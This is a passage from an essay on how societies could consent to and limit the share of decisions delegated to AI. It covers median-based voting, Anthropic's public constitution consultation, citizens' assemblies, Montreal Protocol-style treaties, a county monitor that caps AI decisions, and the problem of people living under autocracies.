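But a method can pass that test in each separate decision and still fail it for the decisions combined, as Ana, Ben and Cleo's votes showed. Bachmann and colleagues don't claim to settle this. They focus on particular systems and leave society-wide governance to others.

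Voting on whole combinations of uses would avoid the problem, but with only twenty uses, the ballot would have to list more than a million combinations.

It might be easier to vote on the total. Bachmann and colleagues borrow a problem from the theory called *portioning*, in which people with different preferences divide something fixed, such as a budget. A county could divide its decisions between people and AI in a similar way. Suppose five residents want people to keep 20%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the decisions. The median is 50%. If the last resident says 100% instead, the median stays at 50%, whereas the average would rise from 54% to 56%. So she has no reason to exaggerate if the county uses the median. A single percentage still treats all decisions as equal, so the county would need separate limits for the ones that matter most.

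### When a company does the asking

AI companies have already run several consultations. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a test model on the results. Landemore notes that in some areas this model's answers were less biased than those of the model trained on the company's own principles, so the public's contribution seems to have improved the product.

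The exercise had little effect on who was in charge. In 2024 Anthropic said it had added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the list it used for Claude. A small team at the company wrote the new constitution of January 2026, with advice from some outside experts and from Claude. Lovely considers the exercise little more than market research, because the company controls what happens to the answers and people are never asked whether the technology should exist.

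His criticism is right about consent, because the participants had no authority over other people, weren't asked how much AI should decide, and couldn't have stopped anything with their answers. The exercise still had some value. Nobody needs a mandate to ask people what they think, and the companies can ask on a scale that no government has matched. Landemore reports that in one week in 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries.

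Putting members of the public on a company's board could give them real power, because a board can dismiss the chief executive. Democracy Without Borders carries a proposal from Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas for a citizens' assembly, with members from all over the world, to join or replace the appointed board members at OpenAI. But the assembly would govern only that company, and a rival without such a board could carry on as before.

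### Treaties

A treaty has a stronger claim to come from bodies entitled to give that consent. Governments negotiate the text, and in most democracies the legislature must approve an important treaty before it binds the country. Legislators can therefore refuse a specific proposal, and many treaties let members leave after giving notice. The United Nations could host the talks. All 193 of its members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*), but the compact commits them to cooperate without setting enforceable limits.

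Some treaties take much longer than others to enter into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several, including the United States, haven't. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, took effect in January 1989, less than a year and a half after governments agreed on it.

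The Montreal Protocol is also the better model for a combined outcome. It limits the total quantity of harmful chemicals that each country may produce and use, rather than judging each factory separately. Experts review the science regularly. If the members can't all agree, a two-thirds majority can tighten existing limits for everyone, provided it includes most rich and most developing countries. No legislature has to ratify the change, since each country consented to the procedure when it joined.

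An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's procedure more easily than its limits. Inspectors can measure chlorofluorocarbons in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for control over decisions. Chlorofluorocarbons also had only a few large producers, which were developing substitutes they could sell. Governments that delegate to AI expect to gain from delegating more, so fewer of them would want to sign.

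### A review that can stop the count

The county's monitor could work in the same way on a smaller scale. It would publish a count of the decisions AI makes. Once that count reached a limit set by the legislature, the monitor would refuse new delegations until the legislature or the voters had considered the matter. Fisheries officials similarly close the season once the fleet has caught its quota, even to boats that are safe and well run.

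The closest AI proposals apply this kind of control to capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting the US government regulate when developers may build systems above a specified capability level. That could give the county more time, but, like the ban on superintelligence, it would not restrict existing systems.

A power to halt only new delegations might not be enough. Suppose the county makes 10,000 important decisions a year, AI makes 4,000 of them, and the limit is 5,000. If the approved systems each take on 10% more cases a year, AI will make 4,400 decisions next year, then 4,840, then 5,324, passing the limit in the third year even if no new delegations are approved. The monitor would therefore also need power over the growth of existing uses. It would have to check whether the staff who officially make decisions really do make them, for example by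 putting deliberate mistakes into the software's recommendations and counting how many the staff catch.

People will also fight over who controls a power like this. Burkina Faso's government shut down a project that had taken years to win approval only eleven days after the release. A ruler who dislikes a particular hospital or newspaper could use an AI limit the same way. A law could reduce the danger by making each halt expire after six months unless the legislature confirms it.

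### Capture and delay

Choosing jurors by lot makes some kinds of capture harder. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an online essay that proposes citizen juries to oversee advanced AI, says that random selection shields jurors from capture. Lobbyists can't cultivate jurors before anyone knows who they are, and jurors have no election campaigns to fund. But someone has to choose the briefing papers and experts that jurors learn from. In Bana, the project seeking approval did the explaining. For AI, the people who know most about the systems tend to work for the companies that sell them. If an AI model then summarises the jurors' arguments, its maker gains another chance to influence the result. A sensible rule would let opponents of a proposal write part of the briefing and check the summary.

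Delay is harder to avoid. In a February podcast quoted by Lovely, Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do it today "because the legislative process is so slow". Ireland took about eighteen months from the assembly's first discussions of abortion to the vote. Claude's rise in Anthropic's research took a third of that time.

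If decisions take that long, a legislature could let existing uses continue in the meantime but require organisations to keep enough staff and records to take the work back. The hospital's patients would keep the benefits of better software during the debate, and voters would still have a real choice at the end. The extra staff would cost money, and some would probably have little to do.

### People whose governments don't ask them

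The V-Dem Institute in Sweden estimated that about 72% of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024. A treaty could include them only through rulers they can't remove, and approval by a parliament those rulers control would add little. A global assembly could try to include them directly, but their governments might choose the members, refuse to let them travel, or punish them for what they said. Leaving them out would be worse in one respect, because most of humanity would have no part in a decision made in humanity's name.

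None of these procedures can give such people a body entitled to consent for them. Governments could still use the procedures to settle other things. For example, two autocracies can make a binding promise to slow down, which may make their citizens safer. Democracies can also obtain their own citizens' consent to the share of decisions that AI makes at home, though they couldn't claim that the rest of the world had agreed.
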